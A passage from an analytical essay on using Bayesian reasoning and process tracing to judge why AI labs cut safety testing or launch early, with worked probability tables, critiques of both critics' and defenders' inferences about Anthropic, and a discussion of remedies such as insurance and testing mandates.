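| Straw in the wind | The rival launches in the same week | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |

The last column applies only if someone has searched well enough that they would have found the evidence if it existed. Outsiders who have never seen a lab's messages learn nothing from failing to find a smoking gun in them.

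Humphreys and Jacobs point out in *Mixing Methods* that early accounts treated the tests as absolute. Failing a hoop test eliminated an explanation, and a smoking gun proved one. Real evidence is seldom that conclusive. *A p-value for Process Tracing and other N=1 Studies* (2023) observes that one can always imagine another cause of even the strongest smoking gun. For example, a manager might write the message in the table to encourage a tired team after the date was already fixed. Collier notes that a knife in the Holmes story could count as a smoking gun or as a straw in the wind, depending on how odd one thinks it was for the trainer to have it.

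The effect of a test also depends on the prior. Humphreys and Jacobs give the example of a crowd in which nearly everyone is innocent, so most people holding smoking guns are innocent too. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a very rich lab launched early because it was short of cash. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises this to only 17%. If the chance started at 20%, the same evidence would raise it to 83%.

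### A worked case

Suppose a lab cuts its usual test period, launches in the same week as a rival, and publishes its safety report late and with errors. An analyst wants to know which of four explanations mattered most: cash (financial pressure), a rival (competitive racing), the product (product reasoning) or disarray. The lab is invented, and all the numbers in the table are judgements made for this example.

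| | Cash | Rival | Product | Disarray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Likelihood of a cut test period | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood of a rival launch the same week | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood of a late report with errors | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Prior × all three likelihoods | 0.0120 | 0.0432 | 0.0063 | 0.0126 |
| Result | 16% | 58% | 9% | 17% |

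For cash, the calculation is 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.0120. The four products add up to 0.0741, and dividing each by this total gives the bottom row.

When the facts are added one at a time, the cut test period comes first and raises the rival explanation from 30% to 40%. It lowers disarray from 15% to 13%. A disorganised lab would cut its tests fairly often, but the cut was slightly more probable under the other explanations taken together. The rival's launch then raises the rival explanation to 58%. The late report hardly changes that figure, but it lowers the product explanation from 17% to 9% and raises disarray from 10% to 17%.

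The 58% is the probability that rivalry was the dominant motive, not rivalry's share of the decision. If the numbers were right, a journalist who reported in every such case that the lab had mainly been racing would be wrong about four times in ten.

### Do intelligence analysts have a better method?

Intelligence analysts often have to choose between explanations on incomplete evidence, and many learn the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter that sets out the steps, recommends first having a group of people with different perspectives brainstorm the possible explanations. People are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and they can't choose the right answer if it isn't on the list. The analysts then draw up a table of explanations and evidence, mark where the two are inconsistent,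 and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.

This resembles Bayes' rule in that evidence that fits every explanation has no effect, but it also ignores much of the evidence that Bayes' rule would use. Suppose an analyst of the invented lab marks evidence as inconsistent with an explanation whenever its likelihood under that explanation is below 0.25. The analyst would mark only the late report, as inconsistent with product reasoning. The cash, rival and disarray explanations would tie, with no evidence marked against them, although Bayes' rule makes the rival explanation more than three times as probable as either of the other two.

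The method also leaves out how probable each explanation was before the evidence was considered. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, note that its results will differ from those of Bayes' rule when some explanations began much more probable than others. The American and British governments have both included the method in guides for analysts, but Dhami and colleagues find its popularity surprising given how little it has been tested.

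The tests so far are discouraging. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), analysts who had trained in the method and used it were slightly less accurate than others from the same cohort who had not, and their probabilities broke the rules of probability more often. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an experiment by Whitesmith in which the method did not reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

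Brainstorming may still be worth keeping, because Mandel and colleagues gave analysts a set task with the explanations supplied, so their experiment couldn't show whether brainstorming helps people think of explanations they would have missed. They also describe earlier research in which adjusting people's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, then averaging them across people, made them more accurate. For a disputed launch, it may therefore help to ask several people for their probabilities separately and combine them afterwards.

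### Where do the likelihoods come from?

Nobody outside a lab knows the motives for its launches, so analysts can't count how often racing labs cut their tests. Counting can help with narrower questions, such as how often two labs launch in the same week by chance. For other questions, Fairfield and Charman advise analysts to imagine that each explanation in turn is true and ask how surprising the evidence would then be. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, describes process tracing as combining existing generalisations with observations from the case. For AI labs, those generalisations might come from studies of other industries, so the resulting likelihoods are rough.

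When the evidence is a statement, Fairfield and Charman recommend treating it as "this source said X" instead of X itself. Suppose a spokesperson says that the lab fixed its launch date months earlier. If the lab was reasoning about the product, this would be true and the spokesperson would probably mention it, so the likelihood of the statement might be 0.8. If the lab was racing, it would probably be false, but the spokesperson might say it anyway, with a likelihood of perhaps 0.4. The likelihood ratio is then 2 in favour of product reasoning. An analyst who took the early date as an established fact would assign a much higher ratio.

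López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, show how much the result can depend on how strong a researcher judges each piece of evidence to be. In their invented example, a researcher asks whether elites or weak institutions brought an authoritarian leader to power. Nine of twelve pieces of evidence favour elites, including a secret memo that looks like a smoking gun. The researcher gives each ordinary piece a ratio of 5 and the memo a ratio of 50. Three of the eight ordinary pieces favouring elites cancel the three against, which leaves 5⁵ × 50, or odds of 156,250 to 1 in favour of elites. A colleague who gives the same evidence ratios of 1.5 and 2 gets 1.5⁵ × 2, or about 15 to 1.

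López and colleagues' solution is to count the evidence instead of judging how strong each piece is. Let θ be the share of all the evidence a researcher could have found that favours elites. The chance that nine of twelve items favour elites is then

220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³

where 220 is the number of ways to choose nine items from twelve. If elites are the right explanation, θ should be above one half, and averaging over all such values gives a chance of 14.7%. If institutions are the right explanation, θ should be one half or less. The average over those values is 0.71%, so the evidence favours elites by about 21 to 1. But someone defending the institutional explanation could choose its most favourable value, exactly one half. The chance is then 5.4%, and the ratio drops to 2.7.

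This approach requires judging only which explanation each piece of evidence favours, not how strongly. However, López and colleagues' model compares only two explanations and excludes evidence that favours both equally. In the invented lab, the shortened test period fits both financial pressure and competitive racing quite well, so it is hard to say which it favours.

For the four-motive case, a simpler check is to try other numbers that a reasonable person might choose.

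| Numbers used | Cash | Rival | Product | Disarray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 58% | 9% | 17% |
| All four priors equal | 20% | 47% | 6% | 27% |
| A defender's priors (0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.10) | 11% | 53% | 20% | 16% |
| Chance of a rival launch without racing is 0.5, not 0.3 | 21% | 46% | 11% | 22% |
| Equal priors and the 0.5 chance together | 24% | 35% | 7% | 34% |

The rival explanation is the most probable in every row, though in the last row it is almost tied with disarray. The product explanation always ends up well below its prior. Across the whole table, these facts count against ordinary product reasoning but don't establish that the lab was racing.

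### Four articles about one launch

Suppose four articles mention that the rival launched in the same week, and the analyst counts each as a separate fact. The launch was twice as probable under the rival explanation as under any other, so it should multiply that explanation's odds by 2. Counting it four times multiplies them by 16. The rival explanation then gets a probability of 92% instead of 58%, and the other three share the remaining 8%.

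The mistake is to reuse the original likelihood for every article. Once the first article has appeared, the analyst should ask how probable the second would be given the first:

likelihood of both = likelihood of the first × likelihood of the second, given the first

Any reporter can see that a rival has launched a model, so the later articles are about equally probable whatever the lab's motive. They therefore leave the estimate at 58%.

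Common sources can be harder to spot than this. Fairfield and Charman imagine a researcher who interviews an informant in December and then finds a newspaper article from May with a similar story. The interview can't have influenced the article, but the informant may have read it. In their Chilean case, they treated similar accounts from a former president and a finance ministry official as one piece of evidence, because the two had probably discussed the reform and come to share an analysis of it.

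An analyst can trace each claim about a lab through its attributions to a document or a person who witnessed the event. An article that cites another outlet adds no evidence unless its reporter confirmed the claim separately. Identical quotations, the same unusual figure or a shared mistake suggest copying even where an article names no source. Comparing the articles in order of publication also helps show whether later ones add any detail that the first could not have supplied. If two articles rely on unnamed insiders, their reporters may have interviewed the same people, so it is safer to count the articles as one source until there is some reason to think otherwise.

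Yicai's account of worried employees recounts an Axios report, so by this standard the two are one source. Eight people spoke to the Financial Times about OpenAI's testing. An analyst might count them as several sources for the claim that tests were shortened, but as only one for the motive.

Partial overlap between items also weakens the combined evidence. In López and colleagues' example, the ratio is 21 to 1 if the twelve items are independent, about 14 to 1 if every pair has a correlation of only 0.02, and 2.2 to 1 if that correlation is 0.30.

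Facts, like reports, can overlap. The worked case treats the cut test period and the late report as separate, but a lab that starts its tests late may have to write its report late whatever its motive. Suppose that, after a cut test period, the likelihoods of a late report with errors are 0.6 for cash, 0.6 for rival, 0.4 for product and 0.8 for disarray. The final probability of disarray is then 13% instead of 17%, while the probability of the rival explanation hardly changes.

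### More than one motive

Bayes' rule in this form requires explanations that exclude one another, and motives often don't. One solution is to ask which motive was dominant, but this hides cases in which two motives mattered equally. Fairfield and Charman discuss presidents who broke their promises on economic policy, perhaps to serve voters and perhaps to enrich themselves. They suggest five options, from almost entirely one motive, through an equal mixture, to almost entirely the other. They admit that the boundary between "mostly" and "predominantly" is hard to define exactly.

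Bennett and colleagues also want the analyst to say how the motives worked together. Their example is whether greed or grievance causes rebellions. Each might make rebellion more likely on its own, or greedy leaders might be able to start one only where their followers already have grievances. The two explanations predict different evidence. Similarly, a lab might respond to a rival and a cash shortage separately, or one might have caused the other.

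Suppose the analyst of the invented lab adds a fifth explanation, that cash and rivalry mattered about equally. This mixture gets a prior of 0.18, taken from the priors for the two separate motives, which leaves 0.12 for mainly cash and 0.20 for mainly rivalry. If the likelihoods for the mixture are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, in the order of the worked case, the probability that the lab was mainly responding to the rival falls from 58% to 38%. The mixture has a probability of 28%, so the chance that rivalry was at least an equal motive is 66%, and the chance that cash was is 38%. These figures add up to more than 100% because both include the mixture. A critic who says that "competition played a major part" is therefore more likely to be right than one who says that competition was the main reason.

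The list must also include every explanation worth considering. A shortage of chips or advice from lawyers could have produced some of the same facts, and neither is in the table. Adding a row for "something else" doesn't solve the problem, because its likelihoods depend on which explanation it stands for. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. If the owner is innocent, the glove could easily be there when the only other suspect is a bitter former spouse who might be framing the owner, but it would be much more surprising if the only other suspect were a stranger. When an analyst thinks of a new explanation, Fairfield and Charman advise adding it by name and starting the calculation again.

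### Signs found by looking for them

Suppose a critic who suspects a lab of racing checks ten independent signs of it, each with a 20% chance of appearing even if the lab isn't racing. The chance that at least one appears anyway is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Finding one is therefore almost no evidence of racing, though the same sign would be some evidence if it were the only one the critic had checked. Defenders can make the same mistake by searching a long safety report for one unusually careful test.

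The best protection is to list the signs before looking and to record the ones that don't appear. In the worked case, suppose the analyst also looks for cuts outside the safety team and finds none. If that absence is half as likely under financial pressure as under the other explanations, the probability of financial pressure falls from 16% to 9%. An analyst who recorded only positive findings would have left it at 16%.

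López and colleagues offer a way to measure how biased a search would have to be to change a conclusion. They set aside the rival explanation only if the ratio is at least 20 when they average over θ on both sides, and still above 1 when they give the rival its most favourable value of θ. In the twelve-item example, a search 1% more likely to find any given item favouring elites than one favouring institutions would reverse the decision, because the original ratio of 20.67 was barely above the threshold. If the researcher counts the secret memo as ten ordinary items, the search would have to be more than twice as likely to find favourable evidence to reverse the decision. López and colleagues also re-examined several published studies, and the most robust result, about how Wikipedia became a trusted source, would have survived a search five times as likely to find favourable evidence.

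Evidence about AI labs is probably gathered in quite a biased way. Unhappy employees have more reason to call a journalist than contented ones, and a company's press office releases mostly good news. These biases are in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Is it worth using numbers?

Fairfield and Charman, who favour this way of reasoning, give several reasons not to do the full calculation every time. Nobody can derive the likelihoods from a theory, so exact figures may only disguise how vague the underlying judgement is. If each figure is replaced with a range, the ends of the range are still arbitrary. Their own analysis of six observations about the Chilean reform needed an appendix longer than the original article, which had also covered three other cases. They also found that a day or two of training wasn't enough for people to apply the method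 successfully, and that people's reasoning may get worse before it gets better.

Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, went further and concluded that the method in its current state "introduces more bias than it corrects for". A similar worry applies to the worked case. The table turns three public and fairly ordinary facts into a figure of 58%, which a reader may remember long after forgetting that the analyst made up the inputs.

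Bennett and colleagues replied to Zaks that analysts can avoid much of the trouble by defining their explanations carefully. This answers the objection about overlapping motives better than the one about invented likelihoods. A more persuasive reply to the second objection is that people who avoid numbers still make the same judgements. A critic who writes that the timing of a launch "strongly suggests" a race has assumed that such timing would be unusual without one, but hasn't told readers how unusual.

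Fairfield and Charman think numbers are most useful when people disagree, because they show where the disagreement lies. In the worked case, the probability of the rival explanation falls below 50% if the chance of a rival launching in the same week without racing is more than about 42%. A critic and a defender of the lab may find that they disagree mainly about that chance, which they could estimate by counting launches. Fairfield and Charman expect the calculation to add little if the evidence all points one way or is too weak to favour any explanation.

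Rough numbers are enough for this calculation. An analyst can say that a fact is "about twice as likely if the lab was racing" without estimating how likely racing was overall, and readers can apply the ratio to their own priors. The analyst can also use the calculation to decide which missing evidence is worth pursuing. Suppose the invented lab releases a dated record showing that it had fixed its launch date before it knew of the rival's plans. If the chance of finding such a record is 10% when rivalry was the dominant motive and 60% otherwise, the probability that rivalry was the dominant motive drops from 58% to 19%.

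## What do critics and defenders read into the evidence that is not there?

Most people who argue about AI labs judge by feel how likely a fact would be under each explanation, and critics and defenders tend to err in opposite directions. This is easiest to see with dates, because anyone can count them.

### How often do dates coincide by chance?

Critics often infer a cause from two events that happen close together. While David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, was attacking Anthropic on X over its support for state regulation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put out a statement to reassure the administration. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes the statement as "clearly designed to calm investors", although Amodei didn't mention the quarrel. The timing suggests he was responding to the attacks, but it doesn't show whom he most wanted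 to calm, since the quarrel could have worried officials, customers and employees too.

Simple arithmetic shows how often launches and funding news would fall close together by accident. Suppose a lab's rivals launch 20 models a year on random dates, and the lab picks its own date at random too. "Within seven days" covers 15 days, the launch day itself and seven on either side. Each rival launch has a 350/365 chance of missing those days, so the chance that at least one hits them is

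1 − (350/365)²⁰ = 57%

With 10 financing events a year, such as funding rounds and share sales, a random date has a 34% chance of falling near one. A critic who accepts either a rival's launch or a financing event as the explanation will find one for 72% of random dates.

The analyst of the invented lab estimated a 30% chance that a rival would launch in the same week even without racing. If "the same week" means within three days either way, 20 rival launches a year on random dates would give a 32% chance, so the estimate was reasonable. With 29 launches a year, the chance would be 43%, and the analyst could no longer conclude that rivalry was more likely than not.

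Real launches aren't spread evenly over the year. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed a recent model from Anthropic, two new ones from OpenAI and two from Google. Suppose that all 20 rival launches fall in the busier half of the year, perhaps because labs avoid holidays and wait for the same new chips. A date picked at random from the year then has a 41% chance of falling within a week of a rival launch, because half the year is empty. But a lab that follows the same calendar as its rivals will also launch in the busy half, so its chance is 82% even if it ignores them.

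A fair test of launch timing would include every launch in a period, not only the suspicious ones. The researcher would decide in advance which events count and how close together two launches must be to count as a match, then compare the lab's real dates with dates chosen at random within the same season. Suppose 9 of a lab's 12 launches came within a week of a rival's. If each launch had a 57% chance of doing so by accident, nine or more matches would occur about 16% of the time. If the chance was 82%, nine is slightly fewer than expected. Eleven matches would be hard to attribute to chance at 57%, but the researcher still wouldn't know which lab was reacting to the other.

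### Does competition excuse a lab?

Some defenders also read too much into rivalry, treating it as if it settled the question. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, asked why anyone should trust Anthropic after it had secretly circulated draft legislation. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), Amodei replied that the company's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a leading company that builds AI responsibly raises standards for others.

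This argument at least predicts that rivals will adopt Anthropic's precautions sooner than they otherwise would. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which fits the prediction, though new laws and public criticism could have had the same effect. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause fits less well, because the company cited its rivals' behaviour as a reason to promise less.

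Lab leaders say they can't halt the race but can run it more safely than others would. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes online as So8res, calls this an "excuse" in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), though he admits he has no confident answer about whether it is moral to build dangerous technology on those terms. He argues that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to "change the circumstances". So if a lab says that competition forced its decision, the next question is what it did to reduce the competition, and what it gave up to do so.

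### How much does the money show?

Critics and defenders can each find figures that suit them in Anthropic's prospectus. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) collects press reports about the prospectus, one of which opens with a loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year. Most of that alarming figure, $72.4 billion, was an accounting adjustment tied to the company's rising valuation. The operating loss was $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, and by Anthropic's own adjusted figures it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion.

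People can make the opposite mistake and take the share sale as proof that money can't have affected the company's decisions. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the sale's final size at $93.5 billion, so the company isn't about to run out of cash. But the sale would cover only about a tenth of the nearly $900 billion in computing contracts that Parekh mentions, and the new shareholders expect growth. When Kaplan and Zingales used Microsoft's cash to show that it could fund whatever it wanted, they weren't arguing that its managers had stopped caring about profit.

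Other critics assume that a company does everything for profit. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports the view of Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. The evidence supported part of this, because the new policy promised less and a reputation for safety helps Anthropic sell. But if adopting the pledge was marketing and abandoning it was also commercial, nothing Anthropic did with the pledge could have counted as evidence against a profit motive.

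If safety were only a selling point, Anthropic should have given it up whenever it became expensive, but it didn't do so when the Pentagon threatened its contract. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its stance on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Even if this warning is boilerplate, it is an odd way to describe something that exists only to attract buyers.

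*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a narrower claim. According to a summary, it suggests that fundraising and competition drive decisions at Anthropic more than formal safety rules do, and it calls the company's trust and board weak and open to investors' influence. If that is right, financial pressure could sway decisions at the company, but this doesn't show that it swayed any particular one. Weak oversight would leave just as much room for fear of a rival to do so.

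### Missing reports and missing disasters

A missing safety report is some evidence that a lab didn't finish its safety tests, but critics can easily treat it as proof. Suppose labs finish their tests before 80% of launches, and fail to publish a report on time for 20% of those launches and 90% of the rest. Then a missing report raises the chance that the tests were unfinished from 20% to 53%, which is enough to justify asking the lab about its tests but not accusing it of launching before they were done. Kevin Bankston handled this well with Gemini 2.5 Pro by naming a possible explanation besides unfinished tests. The evidence at that point showed only that Google had published no results for dangerous capabilities.

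Defenders can read too much into the absence of a disaster. If a lab has launched 20 models and none has caused serious harm, its testing may have been good enough, or it may have been lucky. With a 10% chance of serious harm at each launch, a lab would get through 20 launches without causing any about 12% of the time. Twenty clean launches are evidence against a risk much above 14% per launch, since a lab running such a risk would get that far less than 5% of the time. But for a catastrophe, even a 1% risk per launch would be far too high, and 20 launches are too few to distinguish 1% from zero.

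Harmless incidents can also be a warning. Mowshowitz observed in *AI #192* (October 2026) that people testing defences had carried out most of the important recent hacks, so there had been no major damage. He took this to mean that everyone was on "borrowed time". That is a forecast, but the incidents support it better than they support the idea that existing defences are adequate.

### Publicity stunts and ordinary updates

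A critic who treats every launch as greed and every delay as publicity will find a bad motive in whatever a lab does. The article that found "elements of a publicity stunt" in Anthropic's caution over Mythos Preview also accepted that the caution might be justified. The announcement brought attention, but that doesn't show that Anthropic waited in order to get it. It would help if critics said in advance what sort of delay they wouldn't count as publicity, such as one that the lab never announced, or one that continued at real expense after news coverage had faded.

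The defense "It's just an ordinary update" also can't be tested unless someone says what would count as more than an ordinary update. OpenAI said it published no safety report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". That was true compared with OpenAI's other models, but it gave outsiders no way to tell how capable a model would have to be to need a report.

Frequent releases make the phrase sound more natural than it should, because models released close together can still differ greatly. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, and Mowshowitz thought it looked like a large leap. He had just written about Argon's safety documents, and the new model largely invalidated that work. A defender could give "ordinary" a definite meaning by setting a limit beforehand, such as counting a model as new if it gains more than five points on an agreed set of hacking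 and biology tests.

### Why people make these mistakes

People often explain an act by the character of the person who did it, even when they know circumstances forced it. In 1967 the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked students to read essays for or against Fidel Castro and judge what the writers really thought. Some students believed the writers had chosen their side, and others believed it had been assigned. Even the students who believed it had been assigned judged the pro-Castro writers to be friendlier to Castro than the anti-Castro writers, though the gap was about half as large as among students who believed the writers had chosen.

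If any company in the same position would have launched, a launch is like an essay arguing an assigned position. It is weak evidence that the managers are greedy, just as waiting is weak evidence that they are principled if any company would have waited. However, the habit of explaining other people's acts by their character is less general than textbooks often suggest. Bertram Malle combined 173 studies in 2006 and found almost no overall tendency for people to attribute others' acts to character more than they do their own. The difference did appear for bad outcomes, which are what people mostly argue about with AI labs. People can also attribute too much to circumstances, since a company may have chosen some of them. Anthropic voluntarily signed the computing contracts that are now one of the pressures on it.

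Another habit is to look for evidence that fits an explanation one already has. In 1960 Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers went up. Many students thought of a narrower rule, such as even numbers rising by two, and tried sets like 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules. Only six found the answer without first announcing a wrong one. A critic who collects launches that came just after a rival's is doing much the same. Cases where a rival launched and the lab kept to its plan would be more useful.

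People also judge evidence less critically when they like its conclusion. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed in 1979 that supporters and opponents of the death penalty could read the same two studies and each find the one on their own side more convincing. One critic of Anthropic is unusually open about selecting evidence. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* blames the company's researchers for speeding up AI, but its author calls it "not a balanced analysis" and admits to leaving out the researchers' positive contributions. This selection is reasonable as long as nobody uses the examples to estimate how often Anthropic behaves badly.

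Defenders have their own maxim, Hanlon's razor: never attribute to malice what stupidity can explain. It is useful against critics who see a plot behind every late document. But a manager who rushes a test to beat a rival or please an investor may be neither malicious nor stupid. The maxim is also a poor guide when mistakes keep helping the company. If careless errors were equally likely to make a model look safer or more dangerous, eight in a row would all make it look safer only once in 256 times. Staff might produce such a run without any plot by rechecking only the unfavorable results.

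Sometimes the public record doesn't show whether someone has failed to understand a problem or failed to be candid about it. After the press got hold of Anthropic's draft bill, Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft turned ideas the company had long promoted into legal language for a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that Cimino "does not understand, or at least does not acknowledge" what was wrong with it. In the title, Mowshowitz leaves out the second possibility.

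### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a large group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concluded that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced it, and six days later Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories. The timing was deliberate, since the organisers wrote that they were acting "in light of its public offering".

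The statement is only three sentences long, but nearly every clause combines something Anthropic did with a suggestion about why.

| Claim about Anthropic | What outsiders can check | What depends on motive |
|---|---|---|
| It warns that self-improving AI could escape control | Its public warnings | Nothing |
| It "races to build it first" | How fast it works and what it spends on automating research | Whether it hurries because of rivals |
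| It uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public | Whether it talks about safety when it raises money and hires | Whether it does safety work for that reason |
| It "quietly weakened its safety pledges" | The old and new policies, and how it announced the change | Whether it hoped nobody would notice |
| It "lobbied for self-serving regulation" | Which bills it wrote, backed or opposed, and who would gain | Whether it chose them for its own gain |
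| It is making a "reckless attempt to amass power" | Its market share and political spending | What its leaders want, and what risks they knowingly accept |

The organisers' claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges is largely correct. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that they were referring to the changes of February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The word "quietly" is harder to defend, since Anthropic announced the new policy and one of its founders discussed it with Time magazine. Anthropic's leaders may also have meant the pledge when they made it and later changed their minds.

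The record on regulation is mixed. The organisers say that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, but it also backed California's SB 53, which places duties on Anthropic itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought Anthropic's leaked draft was stronger than a similar federal bill in some ways and weaker in others, and objected that it would have overridden a lot of state law. One could check whether the draft would have helped Anthropic more than its rivals, but even if it would have, that wouldn't prove Anthropic intended this, because a company may sincerely favour rules that it already follows.

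Whether Anthropic is "safe" depends on the standard. Mowshowitz credits it with bold stands that involved some sacrifice, finds other decisions deeply disappointing, and allows that a company can be the best available and still not good enough. Someone who agreed with him on every fact could either accept or reject the claim that Anthropic is safe.

Critics make different claims about motive. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, described "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". People who have convinced themselves are sincere, even if they're wrong. But Alvy (2026), summarising the statement for Spanish readers in *El manifiesto misantrópico*, wrote that Anthropic "finge", or feigns, its concern for safety. The signatories hadn't said that, and evidence that a company weakened a pledge can't show whether its leaders are deceiving others or themselves.

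Each signatory endorsed a text that was already written, so a thousand names aren't a thousand separate observations. Some signatories also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, and now runs another AI company. Anyone who thinks commercial interest explains everything Anthropic does would have to dismiss his signature too. But the list includes people who want AI development to stop and people who want it to go as fast as possible, so a single shared interest is unlikely to explain all the support, although they may have signed for very different reasons.

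Amodei had answered much the same challenge a month earlier with his "race to the top", which dealt more with strategy than with the particular promises Anthropic had changed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that by 26 November Amodei had also replied at length to critics who say Anthropic plans to hand power over to AI. Mowshowitz doesn't think Anthropic has any plan at all. If the critics are right, someone at Anthropic should have discussed the handover or written it down, whereas if Mowshowitz is right, its staff should give conflicting accounts of what happens next.

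## When does the motive matter for what should be done?

If a lab releases a model without testing it properly, the danger to the public is the same whether the lab needed cash, feared a rival or lost track of its schedule. Someone could reasonably object that the motive doesn't matter and the lab should simply finish its tests.

For some purposes, the motive doesn't matter. We can judge whether Google kept its promise to publish a safety report from the promise, the launch date and the date of the report. Under California's law, the main question is whether a company published a framework and followed it. A court may ask what the company knew, but a company can know that its safeguards are inadequate whatever its reason for going ahead. The most urgent step is also the same whatever the motive: test the model, or restrict access to it until it has been tested.

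The objection is much weaker when we want to predict what the lab will do next, because the motive might affect when it cuts testing again. If the motive is financial pressure, the next cut might come with a funding round. If it is competitive racing, the cut might come with a rival's launch, and if it is product reasoning, the cut might come without any outside event.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

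The motive also affects which remedy will work. In the earlier example, delay cost each of the three labs $4 million a week, and each tested for three weeks. The table shows how long each would test if an agreement among rivals removed the part of that cost due to competition, or if a patient investor removed the part due to cash pressure.

| Lab | Weeks tested now | Rivals agree to wait | Investor removes the need for cash |
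|---|---|---|---|
| Short of cash | 3 | 3.4 | 12 |
| Afraid of a rival | 3 | 12 | 3.4 |
| Eager to serve users | 3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

An agreement that gives one lab nine more weeks of testing gives a lab that is short of cash only about three more days. A disorganised lab would have a longer plan under the agreement, but it would still lose three weeks to a late handover.

When the cause is disarray, the remedy is an audit to find where the work got stuck and one named person with the power to hold up a launch. The right fix for OpenAI's missing risk tiers, for example, depends on why they are missing. Giving someone the job of assigning the tiers might solve the problem quickly if nobody at the company had that job, but it wouldn't help if the company's lawyers had decided that it didn't have to publish them.

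When a decision comes from honest product judgement, the remedy is better standards of evidence, such as agreeing in advance which test results would count as dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had access to private data, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If both were judging in good faith, they needed a clearer threshold, which neither money nor an agreement among rivals would provide.

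If the motive is financial pressure, possible remedies include different funding, liability and insurance. Liability alone has little effect on a firm that can't pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a lab with $10 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and could halve that chance with $20 million of extra tests. The tests would save society $50 million a year on average. But they would save the lab only $5 million, because it can't lose more than its $10 billion, so it would skip them. If it had to buy full insurance at a price that reflected the risk, the tests would cut its premium by about $50 million, and it would gain by running them.

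Insurance can also make firms less careful, since somebody else pays for the damage, and Trout notes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers. He therefore favours a narrow mandate to insure against catastrophic risks, with a specialised insurer that the developers would ideally own together. The mandate would bar "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

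The lab also has to pay insurance premiums now, so insurance may help more with a lab that is too poor to pay for a disaster than with one that needs cash this quarter. The second lab needs longer-term funding, or investors who don't make their money conditional on a launch.

Some rules work whatever a lab's motive. Earlier in 2026, Amodei argued for regulation modelled on America's Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory technical tests for every frontier model. An aircraft has to pass its tests whether its maker is in financial trouble, racing a competitor or badly run.

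Even so, the motive affects how hard such a rule is to enforce. Suppose the law requires six weeks of testing. For the lab that is short of cash, the three extra weeks cost $12 million and are worth about $8.3 million, so it would gain $3.7 million by evading the rule, perhaps by calling a new model an update. The lab that fears a rival has less reason to cheat, because the rule delays the rival too. If that removes the part of its delay cost that comes from the rival, it will want to test for twelve weeks anyway. An inspector with limited time should therefore watch the cash-short lab more closely.

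It is sometimes better to start with the remedy for a less probable cause. In the worked case, rivalry had a probability of 58% and disarray 17%. But an audit to address disarray might take a few months, while an agreement among rivals could take years, and the audit might also uncover records that show whether rivalry was to blame.

### Proposals to slow down together

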